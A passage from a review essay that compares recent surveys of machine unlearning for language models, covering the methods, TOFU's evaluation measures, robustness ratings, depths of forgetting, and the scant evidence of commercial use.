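Lizzo and Heck's UNLEARN performed best in the comparison. It finds the directions in a model's weights used for the unwanted task, subtracts any part they share with similar tasks worth keeping, and removes the rest. It passed on all three tasks with almost no loss of utility. An independent group would need to replicate the result before anyone could rank the method first.

Lizzo and Heck set the p-value threshold at 0.1, while it was 0.05 in the NPO paper. A higher p-value is better on TOFU, so Lizzo and Heck's threshold is stricter, and FLAT might have passed at the usual 0.05.

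They also misdescribe TOFU's forget quality test, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. They write that it compares the unlearned model with the original, and that a high value indicates strong forgetting. By that definition, a model that had forgotten nothing would get a perfect score. The plotted results appear to use the correct comparison, because weak methods score badly even on the smallest task, where these methods barely change the model. This is the second survey to explain one of TOFU's measures wrongly, after Li, Geng and colleagues reversed the truth ratio.

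Tu and colleagues sort methods by the problem each tries to solve: loss of performance, incomplete forgetting, cost, or lack of access to the weights. A developer may find this more useful than a taxonomy of loss functions. They have also abandoned precise localisation, writing that a concept is spread across the network and that finding every relevant parameter is intractable.

Their definition of success repeats an older problem. They ask an unlearning method to achieve

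$$\max_{\theta_u}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(F(D_f;\theta),\,F(D_f;\theta_u)\big),$$

where $F(D_f;\theta)$ and $F(D_f;\theta_u)$ are the outputs of the original and unlearned models on the forget set. The unlearned model should thus move as far as possible from the original. Shortly afterwards they define exact unlearning as zero distance from the retrained model, which is a different goal. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and a retrained model would still manage 20% by inference. The second definition asks for 20%, while the first would prefer a model that is never right.

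### Ratings that changed and ratings that did not

The July survey by Shankar and colleagues revises the 2025 ratings most directly. It distinguishes three depths of forgetting. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material in response to ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces of the material are weaker, but an attacker may recover some of it. True forgetting means the model matches one trained without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

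| Kind of method | Robustness, Li and Geng's group, 2025 | Robustness, Shankar and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | High | Low |
| NPO | Medium | Moderate |
| Updating only selected weights | High | Low to moderate (SalUn) |

The newer survey lowers the two ratings that experiments had undermined and leaves NPO's unchanged. SalUn, the example in the last row, updates only the weights with the largest forget-set gradients. The comparison between the surveys is loose because the newer one rates methods relative to other gradient-based methods and, like the older grid, gives no numerical cut-offs.

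Shankar and colleagues also reverse a judgement about which material needs the deepest forgetting. Ren and colleagues had suggested that privacy law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues instead base their judgement on what an attacker could do. They consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text and attenuation sufficient for personal data, but require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge because a determined attacker may have the weights. They cite an attack by Łucki and colleagues that raised an unlearned model's biology accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The newer ordering is more convincing on security, but it does not settle what the law requires, since someone who asks a company to erase a record may be entitled to that whether or not an attacker could extract it.

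The survey goes too far in treating true forgetting as a defence against every kind of attacker. Bogen and colleagues showed that a retrained model can sometimes work out a missing fact from what remains, so an unlearned model that matched the retrained one would not stop a patient attacker with ordinary biology texts.

Shankar and colleagues disclose more than most about how they found their papers. They list their search terms for four databases and limit the search to 2023 through 2026, so readers can judge how current the survey is, but their table of methods also includes entries from 2019, 2020 and 2022.

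### Results that came too late for the 2025 surveys

The newest method in that table is CATNIP, from 2026. Shankar and colleagues class it as behavioural suppression with moderate robustness, the same rating they give NPO, from 2024. If they are right, two years of new loss functions have done little to make forgetting more thorough.

The more important results of 2026 concern measurement. Boglioni and colleagues experimented with facts confined to known weights, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* used a comparison with a model that never learned the material. Both results bear on the surveys' central question of whether knowledge is gone or hidden, but no survey from 2025 could have used them.

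Shankar and colleagues also describe work that may soon date other conclusions. One is Ren and colleagues' observation that no theory guarantees removal by gradient ascent. Forgetting-MarI, a 2025 method, comes with a mathematical bound on how much influence the forget set still has. It penalises only what the forget set adds to the retain set:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_t^{d},\,p_t^{r}\big).$$

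Here $p_t^{d}$ is the prediction for token $t$ based on both sets, $p_t^{r}$ is the prediction based on the retain set alone, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two predictions' KL divergences from their midpoint. If "Paris" and one other word are the only options, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in both predictions, the divergence is zero and there is nothing to reduce for that token. If the probability is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, the divergence is about 0.37, which training is meant to reduce.

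This is much closer to the classical definition than making an answer unlikely. However, the guarantee concerns how well an attacker could detect the forgotten text from the model's predictions, and Shankar and colleagues say only that the method approaches attenuation. It therefore weakens the older conclusion but does not overturn it.

The conclusion that unlearning research is confined to small models may also be outdated. Garg and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, show that gradient ascent can make weights grow without limit. They pass the product of a LoRA adapter's two matrices through a sine function, so that each entry stays between −1 and 1 before scaling. The method remained stable on a model with 70 billion parameters, where the version with an ordinary adapter failed. The survey still classifies the result as suppression rather than removal.

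A third finding explains why NPO can leave paraphrases behind. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so probability taken from one answer goes to others. Suppose a model gives the exact answer 60%, a paraphrase 10% and everything else 30%. If unlearning removes the exact answer and leaves the other scores unchanged, the paraphrase rises to 25%. Shankar and colleagues say this squeezing effect follows mathematically from how models turn scores into probabilities and applies to all such training. However, the probability doesn't have to go to paraphrases. A method that also trains the model towards a refusal could shift most of it to the refusal.

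### Unlearning in released models

There is little published evidence that companies use unlearning. In 2025, Ren and colleagues looked for real cases to learn whether a person requesting unlearning should submit a concept or a set of documents. They found no commercial product that offered unlearning or claimed to include it. The best-known public release is a research model, the version of Llama 2 from which Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter.

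A year later, the nearest example in Shankar and colleagues' survey is OpenAI, which introduced ways for users to request erasure after Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023. The survey calls this one of the first compliance measures tied directly to unlearning obligations, but it gives no evidence that OpenAI changed the weights of an existing model. A company can instead respond to an erasure request by deleting stored conversations, leaving the data out of the next training run or blocking a name in the output.

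Regulators have sometimes asked for more drastic measures than unlearning. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission called for a weight-loss app from WW International to be destroyed because its model contained illegally obtained health information from children. They present unlearning as an alternative to destroying the whole model, but a regulator would first need some way to verify that the unlearning had worked.

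Ren and colleagues think damage to the rest of the model is the main obstacle to adopting unlearning. They point out that developers test a model on their own internal tasks before release, and would accept unlearning only if those results held steady. The utility scores in the surveys come from public benchmarks, so a method rated "high" might still fail a developer's internal tests and go unused.
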